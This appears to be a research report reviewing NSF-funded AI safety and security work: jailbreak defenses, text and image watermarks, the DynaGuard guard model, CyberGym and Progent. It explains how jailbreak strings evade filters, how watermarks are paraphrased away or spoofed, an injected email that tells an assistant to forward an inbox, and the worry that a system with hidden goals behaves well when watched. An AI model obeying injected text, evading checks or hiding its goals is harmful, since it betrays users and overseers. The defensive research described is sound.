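TRAILS helped fund research on watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify text or images made by AI, and on a guard model, which checks a chatbot's conversations against rules that its user writes. This work adds checks around a model but does not make the model itself harder to fool. In 2023, many of the same researchers also tested defenses against attacks on chatbots, but their paper does not acknowledge TRAILS. Tom Goldstein, who leads the institute's technical strand, is an author of all four studies.

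### Simple defenses against jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. People first found jailbreaks by trial and error. In 2023, Zou and colleagues automated the search with a program that looks for a string of apparent nonsense which, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tried several standard defenses against this attack, most of them borrowed from research on image recognition. The paper has no acknowledgments, so it does not count as TRAILS output, but it is useful background because it shows what simple defenses could do when the institute began.

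The first defense was a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a prompt of n tokens,

log(perplexity) = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)],

where each p is the probability that the model gives to a token in light of the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10. In a string of nonsense each token might have a probability of 1 in 10,000, for a perplexity of 10,000. The filter rejects any prompt above a fixed limit. A stricter version checks the prompt ten tokens at a time, so that a short burst of nonsense cannot hide in a long normal text.

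In paraphrasing, a second model (here ChatGPT) rewrites each prompt before the chatbot sees it. The new version usually keeps the request but loses the exact string the attack depends on. The team also tried a milder variant that only splits words into smaller tokens.

Adversarial training changes the model itself by adding attacks to its training data, along with the refusals developers want. Finding a single attack string could take hours, so Jain and colleagues used harmful prompts written by people instead.

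| Defense | Model | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Cost in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna | 79% | 0% | Wrongly flags 6% of normal prompts, or 9% in the stricter version (average of five models) |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna | 79% | 5% | Answers about 10% worse |
| Splitting words | Vicuna | 79% | 52% | Win rate against a reference model falls from 54% to 48% |
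| Adversarial training | LLaMA | 96% | 95–96% | Win rate falls from 49% to 45–47% |

In tests by Jain and colleagues, the perplexity filter stopped nearly every attack string on all five models. But they had set the limit at the highest perplexity of any plainly worded harmful request in their test set, so the filter let all of those requests through. It checks only whether a prompt reads like normal text and cannot detect whether the request is dangerous.

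After paraphrasing, Vicuna answered 5% of harmful requests, the same share as without an attack. Paraphrasing mostly removes the attack, so the result depends heavily on how well developers trained the chatbot to refuse. Another model, Alpaca, answered 95% of harmful requests without an attack and still answered 88% after paraphrasing. Jain and colleagues attribute that small improvement to ChatGPT, which sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request. These rates are somewhat rough because the team counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I'm sorry", so a useless reply could count as a success.

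Adversarial training barely helped, but it did not include the kind of attack later used on the models, so this was not a full test of the idea. When the team also trained a model away from harmful answers, the model began to repeat the same token in reply to almost every prompt.

Jain and colleagues also studied attackers who know about the defense. When the search program also had to keep perplexity low, nearly all of its strings passed the simple filter, but only about 20% passed the stricter one. The best variant succeeded 52% of the time, and 32% of its strings passed the stricter filter. An attacker with full access to the paraphrasing model could make it reproduce an attack string exactly, though this is harder when the paraphraser is secret.

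Most businesses would not accept a filter that rejects about 9% of ordinary users' prompts. The team suggested paraphrasing only the prompts that the filter flags, so that these users would get a slightly worse answer instead of no answer.

The significance of these successes was already doubtful in 2023. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) describes tests in which the best automated methods failed to find a successful attack that the researchers knew existed. A defense can therefore survive such methods without being strong. Jain and colleagues themselves also warned that text attacks might improve quickly.

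Other researchers soon found more sophisticated attacks that easily got past both filtering and paraphrasing. Both defenses are inherently weak against fluent attacks, such as a persuasive false story about why the user needs the information, because the text has normal perplexity and keeps its meaning when another model rewrites it. The chatbots of 2025 and 2026 can write thousands of such stories. A perplexity filter can still catch nonsense strings with little computation, but the percentages in the table come from small models of early 2023, and readers should not expect them to hold for current models and attackers.

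### Watermarks in text

The institute has a better claim to the research on watermarks, though not to the original method, which Kirchenbauer, Goldstein and others published in January 2023, five months before the award began. The follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), lists TRAILS in its acknowledgements, after eight other grants and sponsors. Its first version came out in June 2023, the month the award started, so TRAILS can hardly have paid for much of it. But the team later added experiments, including a comparison with a detector that other researchers published in July.

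The method slightly changes how a language model chooses its words:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would fit next.
2. A secret function turns the previous token into the seed of a random number generator, which puts a fraction γ of the vocabulary on a "green list". The other tokens are red. The list is different after each token.
3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
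4. The model picks the next token in the usual way.

If only one word makes sense, as after "the Pacific", the bonus changes little. If several words would do, the model leans toward the green ones. Readers notice nothing, but anybody who has the secret function can work out the lists again and count the green tokens, without needing the model. A person who has never seen the lists will use green tokens at a rate of about γ. For a text with T tokens, of which G are green, the test is

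z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. Suppose T = 200, γ = 0.25 and G = 90. Chance would produce about 50 green tokens, give or take 6.1, so z = 40/6.1, or about 6.5. Fewer than one in a billion unmarked texts would score that high.

Paraphrasing weakens the watermark's signal because each token's color depends on the token before it, so a token is certain to keep its color only if the token before it also survives. Suppose a paraphrase has 200 tokens, and half of them still follow the same token as before. That half contains about 45 green tokens, and the other half contains about 25, as expected by chance. The total of 70 gives a z-score of only 3.3. Roughly one unmarked text in a thousand would score that high, so a teacher who checks thousands of essays could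 not use such a test to accuse anyone.

A longer text makes up for the loss. With the same share of green tokens in 800 tokens, G = 280 and z is back at 6.5. In general, if green tokens are more common than chance by a proportion ε, the detector needs about

T = z²(1−γ) / (γε²)

tokens to reach a given z. For a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, z has to be about 4.3. The original text in the example would need about 85 tokens to reach this score, and the paraphrase about 340. Halving the excess of green tokens quadruples the amount of text needed.

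Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured how much of a watermark remains after real paraphrasing by having GPT-3.5 and a model built for paraphrasing rewrite watermarked text. They report AUC, the probability that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unmarked one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Before paraphrasing, AUC was above 0.999. Afterward, it was 0.05 to 0.15 lower for texts of about 200 tokens, but still above 0.9 for texts that were 600 tokens long before paraphrasing. GPT-3.5 also made detection harder by shortening long passages, sometimes by more than half.

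People were better at removing the watermark. The team asked 14 graduate students to rewrite passages to defeat the detector while keeping the meaning and length, and offered $100 gift certificates for the best rewrites. On average, the detector needed about 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words, to identify their versions with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. By the formula above, about 32% of their tokens were still green, compared with 25% by chance.

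This is impressive for an essay or a long article. It helps much less with fake product reviews and social media bots, because a carefully rewritten review is far too short for detection. Kirchenbauer and colleagues name both among the harms that detection might reduce.

The team also pasted watermarked passages into longer human-written texts. For 600-token documents that were one-quarter watermarked, different parts of the paper give AUCs from below 0.85 to above 0.95. When only a tenth of the text carried the watermark, a test that searches for the stretch with the highest z-score beat the alternatives, including a database of everything the model has generated. The database did as well or better on paraphrases.

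### Who can avoid or misuse a watermark?

The formulas hold for any paraphraser, but the measurements are from 2023. A 2026 model may be able to reword a text more thoroughly than GPT-3.5 without losing the meaning, and the detector would then need more text. The result for the graduate students is probably a safer guide to current models than the result for GPT-3.5.

A user can also choose a model that adds no watermark. Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* that earlier methods add the watermark as the model generates text and depend on keeping the model secret. Those methods do not work for a model that anybody can download, because the person running it can skip the watermarking step. Christ and colleagues instead put the watermark into the model's weights.

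Robustness to editing can be a disadvantage. Someone could take a harmless watermarked text, insert a hateful sentence, and blame the company that runs the model. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) called this attack "piggyback spoofing" in *DualGuard* and found that existing methods mostly defended against paraphrasing instead. In the example with 200 tokens, changing "is" to "is not" would leave z above 6. A detected watermark is therefore good evidence that a model wrote much of a text, but not that it wrote any particular sentence.

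### Watermarks in images

*WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of testing to AI-generated images. TRAILS deserves only part of the credit, because the acknowledgments list it as a funder of Goldstein and Yuxin Wen but not of the other authors. The project is about image generators, so it counts as TRAILS research on robustness but not on language models.

The team attacked three watermarks in 26 ways, using three collections of images. They set each detector to wrongly flag only one unmarked image in 1,000, then measured how many watermarked images it still caught. They also used eight measures of image quality, because an attack that ruins the picture is little use to the attacker.

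Of the three watermarks, StegaStamp adds a signal to the finished image, and Tree-Ring hides a pattern in the random noise from which a generator starts. Stable Signature changes the decoder, the last part of the generator, so that every image it produces carries the signal. The table gives the share of watermarked images that the detectors identified, averaged over attacks of different strengths.

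| What happened to the image | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 93% | 79% | 99.8% |
| Cropping and resizing | 33% | 99.5% | 54% |
| Rotation | 38% | 59% | 36% |
| Another AI model regenerated it once | 61% | 0.1% | 94% |
| Small calculated changes, using the generator's own image encoder | 45% | 99.8% | 100% |

Stable Signature's signal disappears when another model regenerates the image, because that model uses a different decoder. Tree-Ring's detector has to work backward from the image to the original noise, and tiny changes to the pixels can disrupt this calculation. Wen and Goldstein had helped to invent Tree-Ring, so they were partly exposing faults in their own method.

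An and colleagues found that StegaStamp was the most robust watermark overall, probably because its designers trained it on images with realistic damage. Rotation alone still defeated it in almost two-thirds of cases, so their description of all three watermarks as relatively robust to ordinary distortions seems too favorable. StegaStamp can also leave visible marks on the image.

Their clearest advice to companies was to avoid building a watermarked generator around a publicly available encoder, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 3. They also suggested training detectors on more kinds of damage, adding redundant information so that a detector can repair a partly destroyed signal, and combining watermarks with different weaknesses.

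In most of the attacks, the attacker did not know which watermark the image had, so a better-informed attacker could do more damage. The exact rates are for image generators that companies have since replaced, but the benchmark has lasted better. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey of the field, treats WAVES as the first comprehensive test of its kind.

### A guard model that reads the user's own rules

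The institute's most direct contribution to chatbot safety came in September 2025 with *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025). The paper acknowledges support from TRAILS, a DARPA program and the bank Capital One, where two of the authors work.

A guard model is a second model that checks a chatbot's conversations for problems. It can catch a bad answer whether the cause was an attack, a misunderstanding or a mistake. Meta, Google and OpenAI all offer such models, but most of them look for fixed types of harm, such as violence or hate speech. Businesses also worry about other problems. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, offered a customer a refund by mistake, and the airline had to pay. A guard model with fixed categories would not have flagged that conversation, yet it may block a medical chatbot for discussing anatomy.

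DynaGuard takes a chatbot conversation and a list of rules in ordinary English. A shop might write that the chatbot must not give discounts and may accept returns only within 60 days. DynaGuard decides whether the chatbot broke any rule in any of its turns. It can reason in writing before giving a verdict, or give a quick verdict and explain it afterward. The shop can change the policy by editing the list, without retraining the model.

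Hoover and colleagues built their training data in stages:

1. They wrote about 500 rules, expanded them to 5,000 with the help of language models, and removed unclear ones.
2. They combined the rules into 40,000 policies. Most had only a few rules, but the longest had dozens.
3. Language models wrote conversations for each policy. In some of them, the user tries to talk the chatbot into breaking the rules.
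4. GPT-4o judged each conversation against one rule at a time, which is easier than judging a whole policy. DynaGuard had to learn to check all the rules at once.

Three people checked 743 of the harder examples and agreed with 92.6% of the labels. For the test, the team made 543 further examples with more human supervision and with rules that did not occur in training. They report F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of flagged conversations that really broke a rule) and recall R (the share of rule-breaking conversations that the model flagged):

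F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In the table, a perfect score is 100. The numbers 8B and 1.7B are model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | User-written rules | Average of six standard safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B, with reasoning | 73.1 | 81.1 |
| DynaGuard-8B, quick verdict | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | 65.2 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, the model behind DynaGuard-8B | 60.7 | 68.8 |
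| GuardReasoner-8B, with reasoning | 22.0 | 81.5 |
| WildGuard | 20.9 | 80.0 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 13.1 | 72.1 |

The older guard models did very badly on user-written rules, which is not surprising because they were built for other purposes, although GuardReasoner reached 51.1 when it gave quick verdicts. Qwen3-8B, a general model with no guard training, is a better comparison, and it already scored 60.7. Hoover and colleagues' training raised that score by 12 points and improved smaller models far more. On the standard safety tests, DynaGuard was about level with the best older guard.

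A score of 73 is good for a small model but too low to rely on alone. If precision and recall were both 73%, DynaGuard would miss 27 of every 100 violations and raise 27 false alarms for the 73 it caught. In the University of Maryland's *UMD and Capital One Team Up to Reinvent AI Guardrails* (2025), DynaGuard's lead author, Monte Hoover, acknowledged "brittleness" in getting guard models to follow custom policies reliably.

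DynaGuard's explanations can also help a chatbot correct itself. The team gave a small model, Ministral-8B, a standard instruction-following test and let it try again whenever DynaGuard, using the instructions as its rules, found a violation. The model's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%, while three older guard models brought no improvement. Hoover and colleagues did not study how the explanations affect people, which matters because people in the TRAILS fact-checking experiment often believed wrong explanations.

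### How DynaGuard compares in 2026

Hoover and colleagues call DynaGuard competitive with the most advanced reasoning models, but the only commercial model in their main comparison is GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A leading model of 2026 would very probably judge more accurately whether a conversation breaks the rules. DynaGuard is still faster and cheaper, and a bank or hospital can run it on its own computers without sending customers' conversations to another company.

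Their evaluation also left out an attacker who studies DynaGuard and writes messages to fool it. Jain and colleagues had run that kind of test on their much simpler defenses two years earlier, and some failed. DynaGuard's scores are therefore mainly evidence of how well it catches ordinary violations and users who argue with the chatbot. Readers can infer little from them about how it would perform against a determined attacker in 2026, who could use a strong model to try thousands of variations.

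Other researchers have continued in the same direction. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a guard model that identifies every rule an AI agent has broken, whereas DynaGuard's basic verdict is only whether the chatbot broke any. It lists DynaGuard among earlier guards that work with custom policies. There is less evidence that businesses use DynaGuard. Capital One told the university that it planned to use the insights from DynaGuard in further research and that they might help with customer service and risk management, but it did not announce that it had used the model itself.

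## What did ACTION contribute to the security of AI agents?

ACTION's best-documented contribution is CyberGym, a test of how well AI agents can reproduce real software flaws. It relates to the institute's main job, defending computers with AI agents. Several of the same researchers also built Progent, which addresses the separate problem of securing the agents themselves by limiting what an agent can do even after an attacker has misled it, but they do not credit ACTION in the Progent paper.

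### A cycle of human and AI defenders

The security team of a large organization gets more warnings than it can read. Existing AI tools help with single tasks, such as sorting the warnings, and usually cover only part of the system. The ACTION Institute wants agents to work with people through the whole cycle of defense:

1. Before an attack, they look for weaknesses, taking into account how the parts of a system depend on each other.
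2. During an attack, they detect intruders who proceed in many small steps and try to avoid notice.
3. They work out who is responsible, including when several attackers cooperate.
4. They plan the response and recovery, and use what they have learned to make the system harder to attack next time.

Each step has its own research strand, and four more strands develop the underlying AI methods: storing expert knowledge so that agents can keep learning, dividing work between people and agents, judging how groups of agents perform when an adversary interferes, and using game theory to anticipate and deceive attackers. Protecting the agents from tampering is a stated goal of only one of the eight strands, the one on detecting intruders.

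ACTION involves 12 universities and holds NSF award 2229876, which runs from June 2023 to May 2028. By August 2024, NSF had committed $8.3 million of the announced $20 million, according to HigherGov. At least $1 million of that came from NSF's account for donations, so IBM probably contributed it.

ACTION does not seem to publish a list of its papers, so the main way to find them is through their acknowledgments. A poster by Yeke, Yu and colleagues at Purdue, Santa Barbara and Georgia Tech credits the award. It describes a hypothetical attack in which intruders cause an explosion at a power plant, then enter an aqueduct's network and make a water tank overflow. A tool that monitors only the power plant would miss the attack on the aqueduct, and the institute wants its agents to close this kind of gap.

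Detection can also be unreliable, because machine-learning models that spot intruders often fail on a network unlike the one they trained on, or on the same network a few years later. The ACTION Institute reported that a visiting student at Georgia Tech worked in summer 2026 on a way to check whether such a model will adapt to new conditions.

### Finding and fixing flaws without human help

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, teams built AI systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) call the challenge the largest competition of its kind to date.

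Nearly 40 teams submitted systems, and seven reached the final. Two of the seven had ties to ACTION, according to the ACTION Institute's *AIxCC Finalists*. Shellphish is a hacking team with members from Santa Barbara, Arizona State University and Purdue, and ACTION's director, Giovanni Vigna, advises it. Team Atlanta, based at Georgia Tech, included several doctoral students of Wenke Lee, who also worked on the power-plant poster.

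Shellphish's system, ARTIPHISHELL, divides the work among more than 60 specialized agents. Some look for suspected flaws and try to reproduce each one by finding an input that makes the program misbehave. This weeds out false alarms, which language models often produce. Other agents then sort the confirmed flaws, write a patch for each and check the result. The ACTION Institute calls these patches "mathematically sound" but offers no proof, and a patch can pass many checks and still break an untested feature.

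ARTIPHISHELL placed among the top five in the final in August 2025, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Open AI 10 Billion Tokens*. The final had only seven teams, though they had already beaten about 30 others. Team Atlanta won the $4 million first prize, as The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025) reported.

The organizers of the competition, known as AIxCC, planted 70 flaws in the software. Together, the seven systems found 54 (77%) of them and patched 43 (61%), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch, according to the competition's closing presentation. They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted, and patched 11 of them. All 11 patches were for programs in Java rather than C. These totals cover all seven teams, so they are weak evidence of how well ARTIPHISHELL performed.

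The ACTION Institute also reports that finding and patching a flaw cost about $152 on average. However, the organizers calculated this figure per successful task, and a task could be just demonstrating a flaw or just patching one. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. That is too high as an estimate for a single system because several teams often worked on the same flaw. The true cost of a repair is probably between the two figures.

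Some of the results outlasted the contest. The security firm Ada Logics reviewed the list of possible real bugs and confirmed 27 before anyone reported them to the software's maintainers, according to OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software. The finalists agreed to publish their systems for anyone to use, according to the AIxCC archive. A start-up is turning ARTIPHISHELL into a commercial product.

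ACTION's share of the credit for this work is debatable. Vigna has called ARTIPHISHELL "a direct application" of the institute's research, and researchers affiliated with the institute helped build it. But Shellphish has existed since 2005 and specialized in finding flaws automatically long before NSF funded ACTION. The institute bases its claim on shared people and ideas, not on having paid for the system. Team Atlanta's link to ACTION is even weaker, so its victory is little evidence of what the institute contributed.

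### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges partial support from the ACTION award and names no other funder. The team, at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to measure what AI agents can do with real software. Earlier tests had at most 200 tasks, and many used puzzles from hacking contests, which are tidier than real programs.

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, each about a flaw that somebody had already found and fixed in one of 188 software projects. Most of the flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that constantly feeds random inputs to open-source programs to find bugs. The projects include software for playing video, encrypting web traffic and running operating systems. Half the projects have more than about 390,000 lines of code, while the typical patch changed only seven lines.

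In the main version of the test, an agent receives the code as it was before the patch and a description of the flaw, typically 24 words long. It has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, and it can try an input, see what happens and try again. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report, according to research that Wang and colleagues cite.

The scoring does not depend on anyone's opinion. Wang and colleagues run each input x on the program before and after the patch, with extra checks that halt the program if it misuses memory. The agent succeeds if

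crash(before, x) = yes and crash(after, x) = no.

The first condition shows that the input triggers a flaw. The second shows that the flaw is the intended one, because if the patched program also crashes, the agent has found a different flaw.

Agents performed poorly at first. GPT-4.1 solved about 9% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9%, the best result on the full set. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5 solved 22.0% when allowed to reason at length, but only 7.7% with minimal reasoning. Models specially trained for ordinary programming solved 2% or less. Agents did worst on flaws that take a long, complicated input to trigger. They solved only about 10% of the tasks where the known input was longer than 100 bytes, which make up two-thirds of the test.

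The models might have seen some of these flaws during training, since the reports are public. Wang and colleagues compared success rates on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended and found no significant difference. GPT-4.1's rate was 9.7% on the older flaws and 5.6% on the newer ones, but with only 142 newer flaws, this gap could be due to chance.

The agents' wrong answers included 759 inputs that crashed patched programs. The team investigated these crashes and found 18 incomplete patches and nine previously unknown flaws. The nine flaws had been in the software for at least 969 days on average. The team then gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the latest code of 431 projects with no hints, and the two models found 25 more previously unknown flaws. Maintainers had patched 10 of the 34 flaws by the time of the paper's latest version.

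Nearly all of CyberGym's tasks involve memory errors in C or C++ programs, so a high score is little evidence that an agent can deal with other security problems, such as stolen passwords or badly designed websites. CyberGym also does not test whether an agent can repair a flaw or use one to break into a computer.

### From 22% to 83%

Scores rose quickly. The Claude results from Opus 4.5 onward come from *CyberGym*, an unofficial web summary of Anthropic's own tests.

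| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18% |
| GPT-5, with long reasoning (sample of 300) | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83% |

Better agent software or more computing time per task may explain part of the improvement, but no plausible difference in setup would explain the whole rise from 22% to 83%. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which did modestly better than Mythos Preview on security tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). With more than four-fifths of the tasks solved, CyberGym can no longer separate the strongest models well.

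Researchers have responded with harder or broader tests. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes several of the original researchers, uses 920 real flaws from 139 projects and requires agents to discover a flaw, demonstrate it and patch it. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) is a separate test of finding and patching flaws. On November 5, 2026, its leading model, Wonder, scored 80.4% at a cost of $3.66 per test, while MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.4% at $0.05. Finding and fixing flaws therefore no longer requires the most expensive models.

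CyberGym has had more practical use than most of the research in the institutes program. Anthropic and the Chinese developers of the Kimi and GLM models have all reported CyberGym results in the documents they publish with new models.

### Limiting what an agent can do

An agent that reads email or web pages may encounter text that an attacker planted there. If the agent treats that text as an instruction, it may send private data to the attacker or make a payment. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A guard model such as DynaGuard, which TRAILS helped fund, is meant to detect bad behavior, but it is also a language model and can make mistakes.

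*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI agents the principle of least privilege, which computer security has used for decades and which gives a program only the permissions it needs. The paper comes from Berkeley, Santa Barbara and the National University of Singapore, and four of its seven authors also worked on CyberGym. It has no acknowledgments, so it does not count as ACTION output under this report's test, but it addresses the problem NSF raised when it suggested protecting the agents themselves.

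An agent affects the world only through tool calls, such as "send email" or "transfer money", each with details such as a recipient or an amount. Before a call goes through, Progent checks it against rules that allow or forbid a tool under certain conditions. Progent applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches no rule. The check is ordinary software with no language model, so clever wording cannot change how it applies the rules.

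Suppose a user tells an email assistant to summarize this week's messages about the budget and send the summary to Alice. Before the assistant opens any mail, a language model turns the request into two rules:

- Allow reading messages.
- Allow sending a message if the recipient is alice@example.com.

One of the week's messages comes from an attacker and tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to an unfamiliar address. In the worst case, the assistant is completely fooled and tries to obey:

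| What the assistant tries to do | Progent's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read this week's messages | Allow | The first rule covers it |
| Send the inbox to the unfamiliar address | Block | The recipient is not Alice |
| Delete the attacker's message | Block | No rule mentions deleting |
| Send the summary to Alice | Allow | The second rule covers it |

When Progent blocks a call, it returns the reason to the assistant, which can then continue the user's task. The assistant needs to send email here, which a cruder defense would prevent by disabling the whole tool. The danger is in the recipient's address, so the rules have to cover the details of a call as well as the tool.

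### When the rules have to change

Fixed rules are often too strict, because an agent may learn what it needs to do only partway through a task. Suppose one of the messages says that Alice has a new address. A colleague or an attacker could have written it, and the assistant receives the same kind of text either way.

Progent lets a language model propose new rules during the task but does not trust the proposals. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that the current rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only if

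A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that they allow nothing the old rules did not. Forbidding attachments to Alice would pass. Adding her supposed new address would not, and Progent would ask for approval. To decide, it uses a solver, a program that searches for any call that the new rules allow and the old ones block. If no such call exists, the change is safe to apply. An attacker can therefore fool the model that writes the rules and still not gain any new permission without someone approving it.

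A person can give the approval, or a setting can accept or refuse every request. Asking a person about every call would defeat the purpose of an automatic assistant, but only 6% of the rule changes in one set of tests needed approval.

### How well do the limits work?

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and ASB, with GPT-4o as the agent. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, and ASB has ten other kinds of agent. The table shows how often attackers achieved their goal.

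| Test | Without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, rules updated during the task | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, first set of rules only | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. Updating the rules can help agents complete many more tasks. In an earlier version of the work, Slack agents completed 62% of their tasks under fixed rules and 90% when the rules could change.

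For the main results, Shi and colleagues assumed the worst case, a careless user who approves every request for more permissions. This makes the low attack success rates more impressive, but it also means that the formal guarantee gave no protection in those tests. The protection came from GPT-4o, which wrote sensible rules and rarely proposed the permissions an attacker wanted. The result for the first set of rules is in some ways more reassuring, because the model wrote them before it saw any text from an attacker.

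The earlier version has more evidence of how much Progent's protection depends on the model. With weaker models such as GPT-4o mini, letting the model update the rules made attacks considerably more successful. Shi and colleagues also tested Progent against attackers who knew about it and aimed their messages at the model that updates the rules. This raised the attacks' success rate in the banking tasks from 2.8% to 12.5%, though the average over all tasks rose only slightly. When developers instead wrote the rules for ASB by hand and allowed only tools they trusted, no attack succeeded.

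*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because it covers only tool calls, its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and an attacker's text may loosen the rules during an update. The current version of Progent largely addresses the last objection, as long as the person approving the requests checks them carefully. TRAILS's fact-checking experiment, in which people accepted most of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts, suggests that many users would not check carefully.

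The other two objections still hold, and Shi and colleagues concede the first. In the email example, an attacker could get the assistant to send Alice a false summary of the budget, and Progent would allow it because the task is to send Alice a summary. Progent also doesn't help if the assistant gives the user bad advice on screen without calling a tool. It cannot yet handle agents that work by clicking on a screen, where a "call" is only a position in an image.

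Progent also slows agents down. In the earlier tests, the average task took 13 seconds instead of 4.5, almost entirely because a language model had to write and update the rules. Checking the calls took two thousandths of a second per task. A company that writes its own rules would avoid nearly all the delay.

### Does a public hacking test help attackers?

Progent is useful almost only to defenders, but CyberGym measures a skill that attackers also want. An agent that can demonstrate a flaw helps a maintainer understand what to fix, but it also does part of an attacker's work. In the easiest version of the test, the agent also gets the patch. Attackers often study new patches to find ways into computers that do not have them yet, so defenders need to know how quickly AI can do the same.

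In their ethics statement, Wang and colleagues defend publishing the CyberGym test. All the software flaws it includes were already public, and maintainers had patched each one at least three months before the team included it. The team reported the new flaws privately and promised to hold back the inputs that trigger them until a patch was ready or 90 days had passed. They also compare CyberGym to random-input testing, which attackers have long used and defenders now rely on.

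These precautions deal well with the danger from the individual flaws but do less about the general skill, because any developer can download the tasks and train a model to do better on them. Wang and colleagues also pointed out that even the best agents struggled with the test, which was true in 2025 but is no longer reassuring.

Some of the same researchers argue in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) that advanced AI currently favors attackers. A defender has to stop every attempt, because an attacker needs only one success. An attacker can also use an unreliable tool and try again when it fails, but a hospital can't install an unreliable patch on the computers that run its equipment. If this is right, a test that helps developers improve both sides' tools equally could still leave defenders worse off.

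*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) disputes this on the basis of live contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computers at the same time, and the defenders had to keep their services running. In these contests, attack and defense were about equally successful. But the contests did not include the slow process of testing and installing patches in a large organization, which is one of the main reasons Guo and colleagues expect attackers to win.

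There is now some evidence from outside the laboratory. In 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a small group of large American technology companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in their own software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these companies with Chinese and Russian ones that had no access. The companies with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The number of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure did not change, so the share of disclosed flaws exploited that quickly fell by about two-thirds.

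Mosk's findings support the view that AI can help defenders more than attackers, at least when defenders get it first. They do not show what happens when both sides have the same model, and a head start may not last long. By June 2026, skeptics of Anthropic's claims were already pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security tests, as Epoch AI reported. Large companies can make good use of even a short lead, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may get no early access, and attackers can read that project's code too.

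## Did any institute work on alignment?

The institutes have done a little work on alignment and plan more. TRAILS helped fund one study, on controlling when a language model refuses a request. Alignment is one of ARIA's three lines of research, and a newer institute led by the University of Delaware has similar aims, but neither seems to have published results yet. A narrow search found no institute-funded research on stopping a capable system from pursuing its own goals.

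### Three meanings of alignment

Researchers use "alignment" for at least three different aims. Suppose a man who wants to drink less talks to an AI assistant every evening.

- **Fitting stated preferences.** The developer shows people pairs of replies, asks which they like better, and trains the assistant to give the kind they choose.
- **Following intentions.** The assistant helps the man do what he set out to do, within the limits society sets. He might prefer to hear that one night off won't hurt, but that reply doesn't help him drink less.
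- **Preventing goals of its own.** The assistant does not work toward an aim that nobody gave it, such as keeping the man talking for as long as possible.

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), a paper from the University of Maryland, argues that training models to match people's preferences can conflict with helping those people.

Whether a system has goals of its own is the hardest thing to test. A developer can ask people which replies they prefer and check after a few months whether the man is drinking less. But a system with a hidden goal might behave well because it is being watched, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence.

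### Which papers can TRAILS claim?

Furong Huang, a TRAILS member, worked on two alignment papers that don't credit the institute. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) studies how to train a model when people disagree. *GenARM* (2024) uses a reward model to steer another model while it writes, instead of retraining it. Both papers credit DARPA, military research offices, companies and a different NSF grant. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* credits three other NSF grants, one held by Jordan Boyd-Graber of TRAILS.

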